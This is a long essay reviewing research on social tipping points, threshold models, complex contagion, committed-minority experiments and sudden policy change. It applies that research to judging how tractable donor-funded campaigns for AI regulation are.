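People use "tipping point" for almost any rapid change. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026) reviews the term across physics, ecology and the social sciences and finds that its definitions conflict. Some researchers count gradual changes as tipping points, while others require feedback, a threshold and persistence. Abruptness is not necessary for a tipping point. Nor is it sufficient, since an abrupt change such as water freezing can reverse when the heat returns.

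In Granovetter's model, a true tipping point requires a curve that crosses the diagonal three times, at two stable levels of participation and an unstable level between them. If thresholds have a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, his formula gives stable levels below 1% and near 100%, and an unstable level at about 14%. If participation reached only 13%, it would fall back to the lower stable level, but at 16% it would climb to nearly everyone without further pushing. The change would last, because even if half the participants then left, the rest would be enough to bring them back.

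People can influence one another strongly without creating a tipping point. Suppose every 100 new supporters of a law win over 50 others, who win over 25 more, and so on. A campaign that recruits 100 people ends up with 200, so an estimate that counts only direct recruits is too low by half. But a campaign that recruits 200 ends up with 400, so returns are still linear, and growth stops soon after the recruiting does. Support, like an epidemic, sustains its own growth only if each new person brings in more than one other. Evidence that people copy each other therefore doesn't establish that there is a tipping point. Krueger and colleagues cite Californian data in which one more solar installation raised the probability of another by almost a percentage point. This shows social influence, but it doesn't show whether solar power would have kept spreading without subsidies and falling prices.

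Many people may also change their behaviour at once because each is responding to the same outside event. Granovetter borrows Max Weber's example of people on a street who all put up umbrellas when it starts to rain and will take them down when it stops. He considers the model in effect falsified if nearly everyone's threshold is either 0% or 100%, because few people are then responding to one another. A law that a legislature rushes through after a disaster may be a similar reaction to an outside event. However, a shock can also carry a group past a real tipping point, and the new behaviour then continues after the shock has gone. An observer would have to know what happened after the original cause went away to tell the two apart, which is long after the donor has to decide.

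### Preference falsification

Granovetter assumed that people can see what others are doing. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran 1989), the economist Timur Kuran considers what happens when they can't see what others want. He argues that people who dislike their government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak, a behaviour he calls preference falsification.

In Kuran's model, each person chooses which side to support in public by weighing reputation against integrity. Reputation covers rewards and punishments from other people, and a side with more supporters can offer more rewards. Integrity is the discomfort of professing a view one doesn't hold. People ignore their own effect on who governs because it is tiny. Someone who hates the government will therefore switch sides while the opposition is still fairly small, and someone who mildly dislikes it will wait until the opposition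 is large. These switching points are personal thresholds like Granovetter's. People also differ in influence, so a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region.

Kuran works through several cases in which everyone supports the government in public. In one, the tipping point is 50% support for the opposition, and beyond it support would settle at 80%. In another, the opposition has become better at rewarding its supporters, perhaps with money from abroad. The tipping point has fallen to 20%, and beyond it everyone would change sides. He scores each situation by the size of the possible change minus the push needed to start it, and the score rises from 0.3 to 0.8. Public opposition is zero in both cases, so an observer would see no progress.

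Private discontent can't start the change by itself. In another of Kuran's cases, a fifth of the population wholly opposes the government in private, but nobody speaks up. Even when some people do speak up, the opposition may not succeed. If it became attractive enough for a few people to declare themselves but private opinion was less favourable, open opposition could rise from zero to 5% and stop there, with the next tipping point at 25%. A campaign in that position would have made its first visible gains, but its support would not keep growing by itself.

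Kuran cites the revolutions in France in 1789, Russia in February 1917 and Iran in 1978–79 as evidence that such changes surprise even well-informed people. A CIA study called Iran an island of stability 16 months before the monarchy fell. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. As late as that December, his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa ran out in April. Lenin told a Swiss audience in early 1917 that older men like himself would not live to see Russia's great explosion.

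Afterwards, these revolutions looked inevitable. Once it is safe to complain, people reveal grievances they had kept to themselves, and historians can use them to support almost any theory of why the revolution happened. Kuran adds that people tend to see trends in the past that nobody could have seen at the time. Alexis de Tocqueville's history of the French Revolution records how little Louis XVI suspected, but Tocqueville also wrote that chance had played no part in its outbreak. Kuran later published an article titled *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995).

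For a donor, the hindsight problem matters at least as much as the surprise. Histories of successful campaigns will tend to make the threshold look more visible than it was and to credit whoever was active just before the change. Kuran also chose his cases because they were surprises, so they can't show how often hidden discontent leads to collapse. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2019), which tested his theory in computer simulations, describes revolutionary cascades as possible but rare. Kuran cites a 1987 observation that regimes as inefficient as those in Albania and North Korea tend to survive as long as their elites stay united. Albania's regime fell a few years later, while North Korea's is still in power.

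The theory probably fits AI regulation less well than it fits dictatorship. A voter in a democracy risks little by telling a pollster that AI companies need stricter rules. Preference falsification is more plausible among legislators who fear well-funded opponents and employees of AI companies, because both groups could suffer for being among the first to speak.

### Correcting beliefs in Saudi Arabia

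*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports an experiment in Saudi Arabia on whether people change their behaviour when they learn what others privately think. The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. The men came to sessions of 30 people from the same area, and on average each knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers also paid the men for accurate guesses of how many others in the room agreed, and about three-quarters guessed too low.

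The researchers then told a random half of the men the true figure for their session. At the end, every man chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. Among men who had not been told the figure, 23% chose the app. Telling men the figure raised this share by 9 percentage points. The whole effect came from men who had underestimated support, which suggests that correcting their estimate mattered, not just mentioning the subject.

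Three to five months later, the wives of men who had received the figure were more likely to have applied for a job outside the home (up 10 percentage points from 6%) and to have interviewed for one (up 5 points from 1%). More of them also had jobs, but that difference was not statistically significant.

A second experiment gave the information to women. A survey company offered about 300 job-seekers a choice between making calls from home and interviewing people in malls for 20% more pay. Of those who heard nothing about men's opinions, 18% chose the malls. The share was 15 percentage points higher among those told that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home.

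These results support the assumption behind both threshold models, that people act partly on what they believe about others. They don't show a tipping point, because the researchers measured the first round of responses and did not follow whether each new working woman led others to work. The size of the misjudgement may depend on the question. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University, largely replicated the finding that people underestimate support for women's work, but found markedly different patterns on questions about its effect on the family.

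Bursztyn and colleagues mention that in 1968 most white Americans substantially overestimated other whites' support for racial segregation. To look for the same kind of error about AI regulation, researchers would need to ask voters or legislators for their own view and their guess about everyone else's. This method is cheap and would work for other subjects, but a poll that asks only for people's own views can't detect the error. Publishing the actual level of support would help a campaign only if people were underestimating it, and could set the campaign back if supporters were overestimating it.

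### Whether anyone can see a threshold in advance

The number of people already taking part in a campaign is easy to count, but it may be a poor guide to how far the campaign is from its tipping point. The table applies Granovetter's formula to two populations with normally distributed thresholds, assuming that people leave if participation falls below their threshold. Lasting converts are people whom the campaign draws at random from the population and who take part from then on whatever others do.

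| | Mean threshold 25, standard deviation 12 | Mean threshold 50, standard deviation 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part now | 4% | 4% |
| Tipping point | 9% | 50% |
| Lasting converts needed to tip the population | 0.4% | 10% |
| What remains of a one-point rise after three rounds | 0.45 points | 0.03 points |

Both populations look the same from outside, but one needs about 25 times as many lasting converts as the other. Suppose converting 0.1% of the population costs $1 million, so the campaign would cost $4 million in the easy case and $100 million in the hard one, and a donor has $5 million. If the donor thinks the two cases are equally likely, the gift has a 50% chance of success. The average-cost rule, which divides the gift by the expected total cost of $52 million, gives only about 10%. If the donor thinks the easy case has a 1 in 20 chance, the true chance of success is 5% and the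 rule gives slightly more. The linear estimate can therefore be far too low when there is a tipping point, but only for a donor who has some reason to believe the population is close to it.

Measuring personal thresholds directly could provide such a reason. Granovetter admits that this is difficult before people have acted, and suggests inferring thresholds from the order in which people adopted something elsewhere. He reports a test by David Dozier, who used monthly records of women adopting family planning in 23 Korean villages. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how a woman's characteristics related to her threshold, then predicted adoption in the other five. The predictions were worse than those of ordinary statistical methods when the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, but far better when they explained more than half, with many close to perfect.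 However, this success depended partly on hindsight, because some of the characteristics could not have been measured before adoption began.

Laboratory results are more encouraging. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, cite controlled experiments in which researchers predicted the location of a tipping point from measurable features of the group. Prediction has been less successful outside the laboratory. According to Krueger and colleagues, early researchers who looked for the share of black residents at which white residents left American neighbourhoods concluded that there was no universal or predictable figure. Later studies did find tipping points, but they differed between cities, and the racial attitudes associated with them changed over time, so a campaigner would have needed a new estimate for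 each city and decade.

Early-warning indicators can be used without measuring thresholds. Near a tipping point, a group recovers slowly from small disturbances, because each one brings in almost enough new people to sustain itself. The bottom row of the table shows this effect. If a march briefly raises participation by one point, nearly half of the rise remains after three rounds in the first population, and almost none in the second. An observer could look for this slow recovery, or for the larger and longer swings in participation that come with it.

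Ecologists have tested early-warning indicators on lakes that can switch from clear to murky water. Krueger and colleagues describe two such experiments. In one, the indicators gave warning more than a year before the lake finished changing. In the other, researchers stopped adding nutrients when the indicators reached preset limits, and reversed a growing algal bloom. In five well-documented shifts in natural lakes, indicators often gave some warning, sometimes years ahead, but they agreed poorly with one another.

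Political campaigns are harder to monitor than lakes. An ecologist can sample a lake every day and compare it with an undisturbed one, while a campaign has only occasional polls and a few legislative votes, and no second country to compare with. Some changes give no warning even with good data. Krueger and colleagues discuss bundles of fibres under load, which have the same mathematical structure as Granovetter's crowd because each break puts more strain on the remaining fibres. A bundle of nearly identical fibres can snap without any earlier breaks. If the fibres vary moderately in strength, they break in larger and larger bursts before the collapse. If they vary widely, damage can build up gradually with no single breaking point.

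Preference falsification is the worst case for these indicators. In Kuran's examples, nobody openly joins the opposition while its expected support is very low, so a small protest attracts no one and there is no slow recovery to measure. Public opposition stays at zero even as the tipping point drops from 50% to 20%. Anonymous surveys that ask for people's own views and their guesses about other people's would be more useful there because they can reveal the gap between private and public opinion, but they would not show how much support each person needs to see before speaking up.

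In some models, a minority's distance from the tipping threshold matters less than how long it persists. When Shymanski and colleagues simulated a committed minority trying to replace an established convention, the minority won in many configurations if the simulation ran long enough, and won much sooner if its members moved around. If a norm about AI behaved like that, a donor's money would make the change happen sooner, and Cotton-Barratt's calculation of the time gained would estimate tractability better than any measure of the distance to the threshold. But in that simulation only one side has members who never change their minds, while AI campaigns face opponents who are also committed and have more money.

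## Complex contagion and the experiments on committed minorities

In Granovetter's riot model, all the rioters can see one another, but most people see only what their friends, colleagues and neighbours do. Whether a behaviour spreads therefore depends partly on who knows whom. Researchers have tested this in networks they built, and have measured how large a determined minority has to be before everyone else follows it. Their best-known figure, 25%, comes from a game in which strangers earned money by typing the same name.

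### Simple and complex contagion

A simple contagion, such as a cold or the score of a match, can spread through a single contact. A complex contagion spreads only to people in contact with at least two others who have already adopted it. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, stress that the number of sources matters, not the number of exposures, so ten invitations from one friend count as one source.

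They suggest four reasons why people might wait for a second source. An action such as a strike may be worth joining only if others join, a strange claim is more believable from several people, a new behaviour looks less deviant once friends have adopted it, and excitement builds in a gathering. Most of these apply to joining a political movement.

A small network shows the difference. Ten people, numbered in order, sit at a round table, and each knows the two nearest people on each side. Persons 1 and 2 start a rumour, which needs one contact to spread. Six people know it after one round and all ten after two. If the same pair start a behaviour that needs two contacts, it takes four rounds to reach everyone, because in each round only the next person on each side knows two adopters.

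Now suppose person 1 drops person 3 and befriends person 6 across the table, while person 2 drops person 10 and befriends person 7. Eight people know the rumour after the first round. The behaviour reaches nobody new, because each of the eight non-adopters knows at most one adopter.

Granovetter argued in 1973 that ties between distant social circles help to spread "whatever is to be diffused". Centola and Macy show that this holds for rumours and diseases but can fail for behaviour. On a large ring, if each person adopts only after *a* contacts have done so, a bridge between two groups needs *a*(*a* + 1)/2 ties. A rumour therefore needs one tie. A behaviour that requires two adopting contacts needs three ties, two to convince the first person in the new group and a third to help that person convince a neighbour.

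Replacing local ties with long ones also weakens existing bridges. If everyone on the ring knows ten others, neighbouring groups share up to 15 ties. When people adopt a behaviour only after two of their contacts have, it needs just three of those ties to spread, so many of the others can be removed without stopping it. If five contacts must adopt first, the behaviour needs all 15 ties, and losing even one stops the spread at that point.

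Centola and Macy then simulated networks of 40,000 people with eight neighbours each. For behaviours that needed only a few contacts, a small number of long ties made no difference and a moderate number sped up the spread. Beyond a critical number of long ties, the behaviour abruptly went from almost always spreading to almost never spreading.

This is a reason for campaigns to concentrate their effort. If people join only after seeing several others do so, an organisation that can afford 60 organisers would do better to put ten in each of six towns than one in each of 60. The towns need not be neighbours. *Complex contagions* (2022), a handbook chapter, points out that social media can connect distant groups through many ties at once.

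### An online health forum

Centola (2010), in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, tested the theory on 1,528 people recruited from health websites. Each joined an online community and received six or eight anonymous "health buddies". Participants got an email whenever a buddy registered for a new health forum. They could not hear of the forum any other way or choose their buddies.

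Centola ran six trials, each with two networks of the same size and the same number of buddies per person. In one network, a participant's buddies were often each other's buddies too. In the other, Centola had shuffled the ties at random, so buddies rarely had buddies in common.

After three weeks, an average of 54% of people in the clustered networks had registered, compared with 38% in the random ones. Registration spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were significantly more likely to register after a second email than after one, and a third email had a smaller additional effect. Centola found no significant effect from further emails, though few people received more than three.

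Registering for a free website is a much smaller step than joining a protest or defying a party leader. If anything, people should need more reinforcement to take those larger steps, which would make clustering matter more. But more than a third of the members of the random networks registered, and the first to do so in each network can have received only one email. The strictest version of the theory predicts that registration would stall in these networks.

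### What changes if people sometimes act on one contact

In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) changed one assumption of the model. A person with two adopting contacts still joins for certain, but a person with only one now joins with a small probability in each round. With this change, long ties usually speed up the spread again.

The behaviour first spreads slowly along the short ties, helped by an occasional early adoption. Once it fills a long enough stretch of the network, two long ties from that stretch will probably lead to the same distant person. That person then has two contacts who have adopted the behaviour, so they adopt it too and start a new stretch elsewhere.

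The probability of joining after one contact can be tiny, but on a ring of n people it has to be well above 1/√n, which is one in a thousand for a population of a million. The figure rises with the number of contacts people need, and for a behaviour that needs four, it is about 3% in a population of the same size.

Eckles and colleagues also simulated the process on real social networks from villages in China, India and Uganda and from American colleges, giving each person a 5% chance of joining after one contact. Replacing a tenth of the ties with random ones made the behaviour spread faster on average in every set of networks. In the Chinese villages, adding 10% more ties at random sped up the spread more than adding 25% more ties between people who already had a friend in common.

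This reversal depends on adopters rarely changing their minds. If people drop the behaviour when they see few others doing it, the early spread collapses before the long ties can help. Eckles and colleagues think purchases and other costly decisions are usually hard enough to undo. Publicly sponsoring a bill is probably also hard for a legislator to undo, but someone who has started raising AI risk at dinner parties can stop at any time.

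Both models begin with a group of adopters who know one another, so neither supports scattering a campaign's first recruits one by one. Once that group is solid, the strict model favours expanding into neighbouring groups, while the noisy one favours introductions to distant ones. *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion* (2025) reports that among long ties able to carry a complex contagion, influence becomes more one-sided as the ties get longer. A campaign that has seen one group follow another therefore can't assume that the influence would also work in reverse.

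### The experiment behind the 25% figure

These studies started with a behaviour that nobody had yet adopted, whereas a campaign to change a norm has to replace something people already do. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) studied that problem in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, with 194 people recruited online and divided into ten groups of 20 to 30.

Everyone in a group saw a picture of the same face. In each round, the software paired people at random, and each partner typed a name for the face. They each gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, though nobody's total could fall below zero. Players saw only their partner's answer and didn't know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name.

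The researchers then had confederates all start using a different name and stick to it. The players could not tell the confederates apart from other players. These confederates were the committed minority, a group who hold to a new behaviour whatever the others do. The design allowed for minorities between 15% and 35%. The researchers ran five pairs of groups, with a minority below 25% in one group of each pair and 25% or more in the other.

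The five smaller minorities, which made up at most 21% of their groups, all failed. They won some converts, but the converts went back to the old name, and on average only 6% of the ordinary players were using the new name at the end. Of the five larger minorities, the four between 25% and 27% converted 72% to 100% of the ordinary players, and the one at 31% converted all of them. In one pair, the successful minority had only one more member than the failed one.

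In a group of 24, five confederates make up 21% and a sixth brings them to 25%, so nothing in the failed groups' results indicated what one more confederate would achieve. This is the clearest experimental support for Côté and Steuwer's criticism of judging by past results. But it comes from only ten groups, and no minority was between 21% and 25%, so the data don't show exactly where the change happens.

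### Memory length and the size of the minority

The researchers expected a threshold near 25% based on a model in which each player remembers the last M names that partners used and picks the most common one. This rule correctly predicted about 80% of the players' choices when M was around 12.

Wyse, Foxall and Tyson (2025), in *Tipping to Climate Action*, write the model as an equation much like Granovetter's. Let C be the committed share of the group, and r the share of all choices that use the new name. Let Φ(r) be the probability that the new name fills most of an ordinary player's memory when the player hears it a share r of the time. The group settles where:

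r = C + (1 − C) × Φ(r)

With a memory of 12 and everyone starting with the old name, the equation predicts that if 21% are committed, about 2% of the ordinary players use the new name at any time. If 24% are committed, about 7% do. Just above 24.2%, the lower equilibrium disappears and everyone switches.

The threshold depends on how much people remember. A player with a short memory may switch after meeting several confederates in a row by chance, while a player with a long memory has a more accurate idea of how common each name is. Centola and colleagues found that a minority needs to be little more than 10% of the group if players remember four meetings, and 40% if they remember 100. They state that the 25% threshold "is not expected to be a universal value".

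A committed minority can be far smaller still if its members move around the network. In simulations by Shymanski and colleagues, a minority whose members stayed in one place had to make up about 25% of the population, while one whose members moved even slightly needed roughly a tenth of that. Doubling the minority cut the time to full adoption by about 65%, other things being equal, and so cut the total work (people multiplied by time) by about 30%. Critics of linear estimates have this kind of increasing return in mind.

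The 25% figure applies to people who remember about a dozen meetings, meet at random and don't care which name wins. Centola and colleagues could choose minority sizes near the threshold because they had measured players' memory in earlier experiments on the same website. Nobody has measured anything similar for voters or legislators deciding about AI.

### Why groups stay with a norm that hurts them

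In the naming game, the old name was as good as the new one, but many norms persist even though most people would be better off without them. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2021) created this situation in a laboratory society by gradually changing its members' preferences. As the old norm became less attractive, each member had to weigh the benefit of abandoning it against the disadvantage of acting differently from the others.

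In 96% of these societies, a threshold model correctly predicted whether the norm would change. When participants could decide how heavily to penalise nonconformity, they set the penalty too high, and harmful norms survived. The people who started a change tended to take risks more willingly and dislike conformity more than others did.

Campaigns can therefore also bring about change by reducing the penalty for going first. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* makes the same general point that early movers often face a penalty, even when everybody has a reason to change. Legal protection for employees who report safety problems, or money to defend a legislator against attack advertising, might do more than recruiting more supporters who are waiting for someone else to move. The experiment's high rate of correct predictions would be harder to match in a real campaign, because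 the experimenters set the participants' payoffs themselves.

People may also refuse to change because of what the change would imply about who they are. Ehret, Constantino and colleagues (2022), in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention*, tested this around the 2020 American presidential election. They formed groups of only Republicans or only Democrats and paid them to coordinate on one of two options. The buttons for the options showed the symbols @ and # in some groups and partisan images, such as a triumphant Trump or a triumphant Biden, in others. The labels did not affect the payments.

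Once a group had a norm, the researchers changed the payments so that half the players would earn more by choosing the other option, whatever anyone else did. They then measured how far the change spread beyond those players, from 0% if it didn't spread at all to 100% if everybody switched. With neutral symbols, the average was 69%. With partisan images, it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some players switched and others refused, and the groups kept losing money because their members no longer matched.

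The intervention had reached twice the share of the group that sufficed in the naming game, so partisan labels did more than raise the threshold slightly. The labels had also helped the groups agree faster at the beginning. Every Republican group settled on Trump and every Democratic group on Biden. A campaign might likewise grow quickly within one party because its cause fits that party's identity, but the same association might then stop it from spreading further.

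The experiment tested an extreme case, since the change required people to choose the other party's candidate. AI regulation needn't be partisan, and it has a better chance of wide adoption if its supporters keep it that way. The model in *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) suggests that the same intervention can start a tipping process, do very little or provoke a backlash, depending on how burdensome the new behaviour is and how the audience feels about being better or worse off than others.

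### From a naming game to a law

In a naming game, nobody loses out when the convention changes, no lobby opposes the change, and no law has to be passed. Each of these differences from an AI governance campaign affects how much a donor can infer from the 25% figure.

Players in the game lose nothing once the group has switched, but an AI company loses something if it has to delay a release or pay for outside testing, and its investors and customers may too. Centola and colleagues simulated a group that valued the old convention twice as highly as the new one, and found that a committed minority could still win but would have to be much larger. Players in such a group switch only if more than two-thirds of the names they remember are new. Putting this rule into the equation above raises the threshold from 24% to about 43%. If people value the new convention twice as highly as the old one,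 the threshold falls below 10%.

The game also had no one committed to keeping the old name. The equation can include such opponents. If D is their share of the group, it becomes:

r = C + (1 − C − D) × Φ(r)

With a memory of 12 and no preference between the names, opponents who make up 25% of the group raise the threshold to about 29%. The new name can then reach at most 75% of the group, since the opponents never switch. If opponents exceed about 32%, there is no tipping point, and support rises gradually as the minority committed to the new name grows. An issue on which both sides have large, immovable camps may therefore have roughly the smooth returns that a linear estimate assumes.

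In this model, stubborn opponents matter less than a general preference for the old convention. If that is also true in politics, an industry can protect itself better by persuading the public that regulation would eliminate jobs or let China take the lead than by hiring lobbyists who will never change their minds. But a naming game counts every meeting equally, while in politics lobbyists have more influence than most people, and a committee chair has far more than a voter.

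Finally, a name is in use once a group adopts it, but a country may still lack a law that most of its people want. Wyse and colleagues leave out the step from opinion to policy when they connect the naming-game model to a climate model. In their simulations, emissions are a weighted average of a best-case and a worst-case path, and the weight on the best case is the share of people who express support for climate action. If 60% do, emissions fall 60% of the way from the worst case to the best. They call it a toy model with qualitative results. A campaign for a law spends much of its money on turning opinion into policy.

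The results probably transfer best to small groups whose members benefit from doing the same thing. Suppose a dozen AI companies need a common format for reporting dangerous incidents. Each would gain from using the same format as the others, and few would care which one. If three or four companies adopted a format and refused to use any other, the rest might well adopt it too. An agreement to slow down is different, because a company could gain by breaking it while the others complied.

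### The 3.5% rule

Campaigners also cite a much lower figure, 3.5% of the population. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth studied campaigns to overthrow governments or win territorial independence, and observed that none in the original data had failed when at least that share took part at the campaign's peak. In the United States, 3.5% would be about 12 million people.

The 3.5% figure and the 25% from the naming game measure different things. The 3.5% counts people who turn up for an event, often at some risk, and many others usually sympathise with them. A crowd of that size is therefore partly a sign that a movement already has broad support. The historical record doesn't show what the same crowd would achieve without that support, and paying to bring that many people onto the streets might achieve far less.

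In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2020), Chenoweth cautions that the rule describes a tendency among past campaigns, not a law. Bahrain's uprising of 2011 to 2014 failed although more than 6% of the population took part at its peak. Most successful nonviolent mass movements never reached 3.5%, so it isn't a minimum either. Chenoweth also thinks that organisation, leadership and momentum probably matter as much as numbers, and often have to come first.

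Chenoweth's data cover attempts to remove a government or break away from it, so they give no success rate for ordinary reforms at any level of participation. This is their most important limit for AI campaigns. A government can fall when soldiers and officials stop obeying it, which a very large protest may persuade them to do. A campaign for AI regulation needs the government to stay in place, write a complicated law and enforce it.

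### Whether "tipping point" is a useful term

Some researchers think the term "tipping point" is overused. In *Social tipping points everywhere?* (2023), Manjana Milkoreit warns that people apply it to many kinds of social change without showing that they involve tipping, and that this can make deliberate change look easier than it is. In *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2024), Kopp and colleagues object that the term oversimplifies very different processes in nature and society. They also doubt that it motivates people to act, and would prefer more specific descriptions of each process.

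The experiments above don't settle this dispute, because the critics mostly accept that tipping can happen. They question whether a particular real-world change is an example of it, and whether anyone could have triggered that change on purpose. Ehret and colleagues, who produced tipping in the laboratory, share some of this concern. They warn that policymakers may waste money trying to trigger tipping, because researchers still have limited ability to tell when it is possible.

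An earlier exchange about climate policy shows how supporters respond to criticism. *Social tipping dynamics for stabilizing Earth's climate by 2050* used expert opinion to select six areas where an intervention might cause rapid change, including clean energy subsidies. Critics replied that the proposal needed a better account of how social change happens. In *Reply to Smith et al*, Otto, Donges and colleagues (2020) fully agreed that social movements and processes of change needed deeper study, but maintained that radical change didn't have to come from governments, since investors, homeowners, managers and teachers could all start it.

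Other researchers have responded by tightening the definition. Krueger and colleagues describe recent work that defines tipping points by specific properties and mechanisms that apply across fields. Their review ends with questions for judging whether a claimed tipping point is real, measurable and steerable. The naming game passes all three tests, because researchers could see the feedback between players, estimate the threshold beforehand and add one confederate at a time. A campaign for an AI law would have to show whose support makes others more likely to support it, how many more of those people it needs, and that its money can win them over.

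## From public opinion to law: sudden policy change and how often it happens

Opinion can shift gradually while the law changes all at once, because a legislature either passes a bill or doesn't. Suppose 45 US senators support a bill and a campaign persuades one more each year. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, because a smaller majority can't end a filibuster, in which opponents prolong debate to prevent a vote. The bill therefore can't pass for fourteen years, and it passes in the fifteenth. Support grows at a constant rate and no senator in this example copies another, so the sudden change comes entirely from the voting rule.

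The bill also has to pass the House, and if the president vetoes it, it needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Before any of that, party leaders and committee chairs have to give it time they could give to hundreds of other problems. After that much work, lawmakers have little reason to make only a small change.

### Punctuated equilibrium

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call this pattern punctuated equilibrium. Policy stays almost the same for long periods, then changes a lot in short bursts. The older theory, incrementalism, held that policy moves in small steps as officials bargain over changes to what they already have.

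Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, use Social Security, the American public pension, as an example. Throughout the 1940s, presidents Roosevelt and Truman urged Congress to expand it, committees held hearings, and members introduced bills, 54 of them in 1941 alone. Congress made only two very minor adjustments that decade. Then in 1950 it raised benefits by 77% and brought far more people into the system.

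The explanation is friction. If someone pushes a heavy box across a sticky floor, it stays put until the push is strong enough, and then it lurches. Jones and colleagues write an institution's response as:

R = βS − C

S is the signal from outside, β is the benefit of acting on it, and C is the cost of reaching a decision. Nothing happens while βS is below C. Taken alone, the formula would give only a small response when βS first exceeded C. The sudden, large response comes from accumulated demands, since by 1950 Congress was responding to a decade of them.

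Budgets are good data for testing this because governments set them every year, whether or not anything newsworthy happens. Baumgartner (2012), in *Discrediting the Status Quo*, plotted almost 4,000 yearly changes in about 60 categories of American federal spending from 1947 to 2008. Most were between a 5% cut and a 15% rise, but a surprising number were very large, including increases of more than 150%. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009) found the same pattern in many Western democracies.

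Jones and colleagues compared institutions by kurtosis, a statistic that is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when most changes are tiny and a few are huge.

| What they measured changes in | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Vote shares in House elections | 3.7 |
| Vote shares in presidential elections | 5.9 |
| Executive orders on a topic | 9.8 |
| Laws passed on a topic | 23.8 |
| House hearings on a topic | 29.3 |
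| Budget for a category of spending | 85.3 |

Election results change much less abruptly than laws or budgets, which fits the idea that institutions turn fairly smooth changes in opinion into sudden changes in policy. Executive orders, which a president can issue alone, fall in between. The ranking isn't perfect, since hearings change more abruptly than laws even though they are easier to hold than laws are to pass. The figures for laws also count how many Congress passed on each topic, not how much each law changed policy. But the broad result holds elsewhere. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009) found that friction increases from agenda to final decision in Belgium and Denmark as well as in the United States.

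A campaign cannot use these findings to predict when its own burst of policy change will come. Jones and colleagues compare policy changes to earthquakes, whose sizes follow a statistical law even though nobody can predict a particular earthquake.

### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon explained the timing by arguing that three things develop more or less separately: the problems that officials notice, the proposals that specialists have worked out, and the political mood, including who holds office. A crisis or an election occasionally brings them together and opens a policy window, a short period when people with a proposal ready can get it adopted.

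A campaign that prepares for a policy window can be worth funding even if it has nothing to show in most years. Suppose a window has a 10% chance of opening in any year, and a prepared campaign would raise the law's chance of passing in that window from 20% to 40%. A year of preparation is then worth 0.1 × 0.2, or 2% of the value of the law. In nine years out of ten, on average, no window would open, and an evaluator who looks at results would see none.

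Windows often open because events have discredited the existing policy. Baumgartner gives the example of mortgage regulation after the 2007 financial crisis. Wars have had the largest effects on total spending, and some of those effects lasted. After the American Civil War, federal spending per person settled at more than five times its level two generations earlier. But open windows don't always lead to action. Jones and colleagues think one was open for Social Security during the 1940s, when higher contributions would have brought the wartime government money it badly needed, but Congress didn't act that decade.

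### Norm cascades among states

International rules spread from one government to another because no legislature can pass a law for the whole world. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) describe the life cycle of an international norm. Activists first persuade a few governments to adopt it. If enough do, a "norm cascade" follows, in which other governments join to gain legitimacy, conform or be well thought of. Eventually states take the norm for granted. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest the cascade rarely begins before about a third of states have adopted the norm.

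Their main example is votes for women. By 1930, twenty countries had adopted women's suffrage, about a third of those that existed. This was 82 years after the Seneca Falls Convention launched the American campaign, and about 48 more countries followed in the next twenty years. Every country that adopted it before 1930 did so under strong pressure from its own suffrage movement, but some later adopters faced no domestic pressure. The campaign against land mines moved much faster. About 60 countries supported a ban by May 1997, again roughly a third, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December.

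Finnemore and Sikkink call the one-third figure a tentative hypothesis, and add that some states matter more than others. Britain and France made land mines, so their support counted for more than the support of a country that had none. But not every powerful state has to join. The United States, Russia and China opposed the bans on land mines and cluster munitions, and Petrova argues that new norms can even spread because great powers oppose them.

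The suffrage figures are weaker evidence for a tipping point than they seem. France, Italy and Japan all gave women the vote in 1944 or 1945, as war and its aftermath remade their governments, so part of the surge may have been a shared response to outside events. Both examples are also norms that spread, so we can't tell from them how many other norms reached a third of states and then stalled. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests, for example, is still not in force, although far more than a third of states support it.

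### A public that tips and an institution that gives way

A sudden new law can therefore have two different causes. Public opinion may have reached a tipping point, where each new supporter makes others more likely to join and support rises suddenly. Or opinion may have been favourable for years before an institution acted, because a few votes changed or a political opportunity arose.

When public opinion is near a tipping point, persuading a few people can win over many others, but nobody can tell how many are needed. If a legislature is the obstacle, the number of votes a bill still needs is often public, and persuading more voters may achieve nothing unless it changes how legislators vote.

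A norm lasts because people expect one another to follow it, while a law lasts partly because repealing it means getting past the same committees, filibusters and vetoes that delayed it. These obstacles protect even a law that passed narrowly.

Public persuasion and protest act mainly on public opinion, and can cause it to tip only where people respond to one another. Lobbying and electoral spending act on the legislature by changing who votes on a bill, how they vote and whether the bill gets a vote. A ballot initiative bypasses the legislature and lets voters pass a law directly, with a threshold of 50%. Campaigns for company pledges or international treaties target small groups whose members watch each other closely, so a cascade is possible without any change in public opinion.

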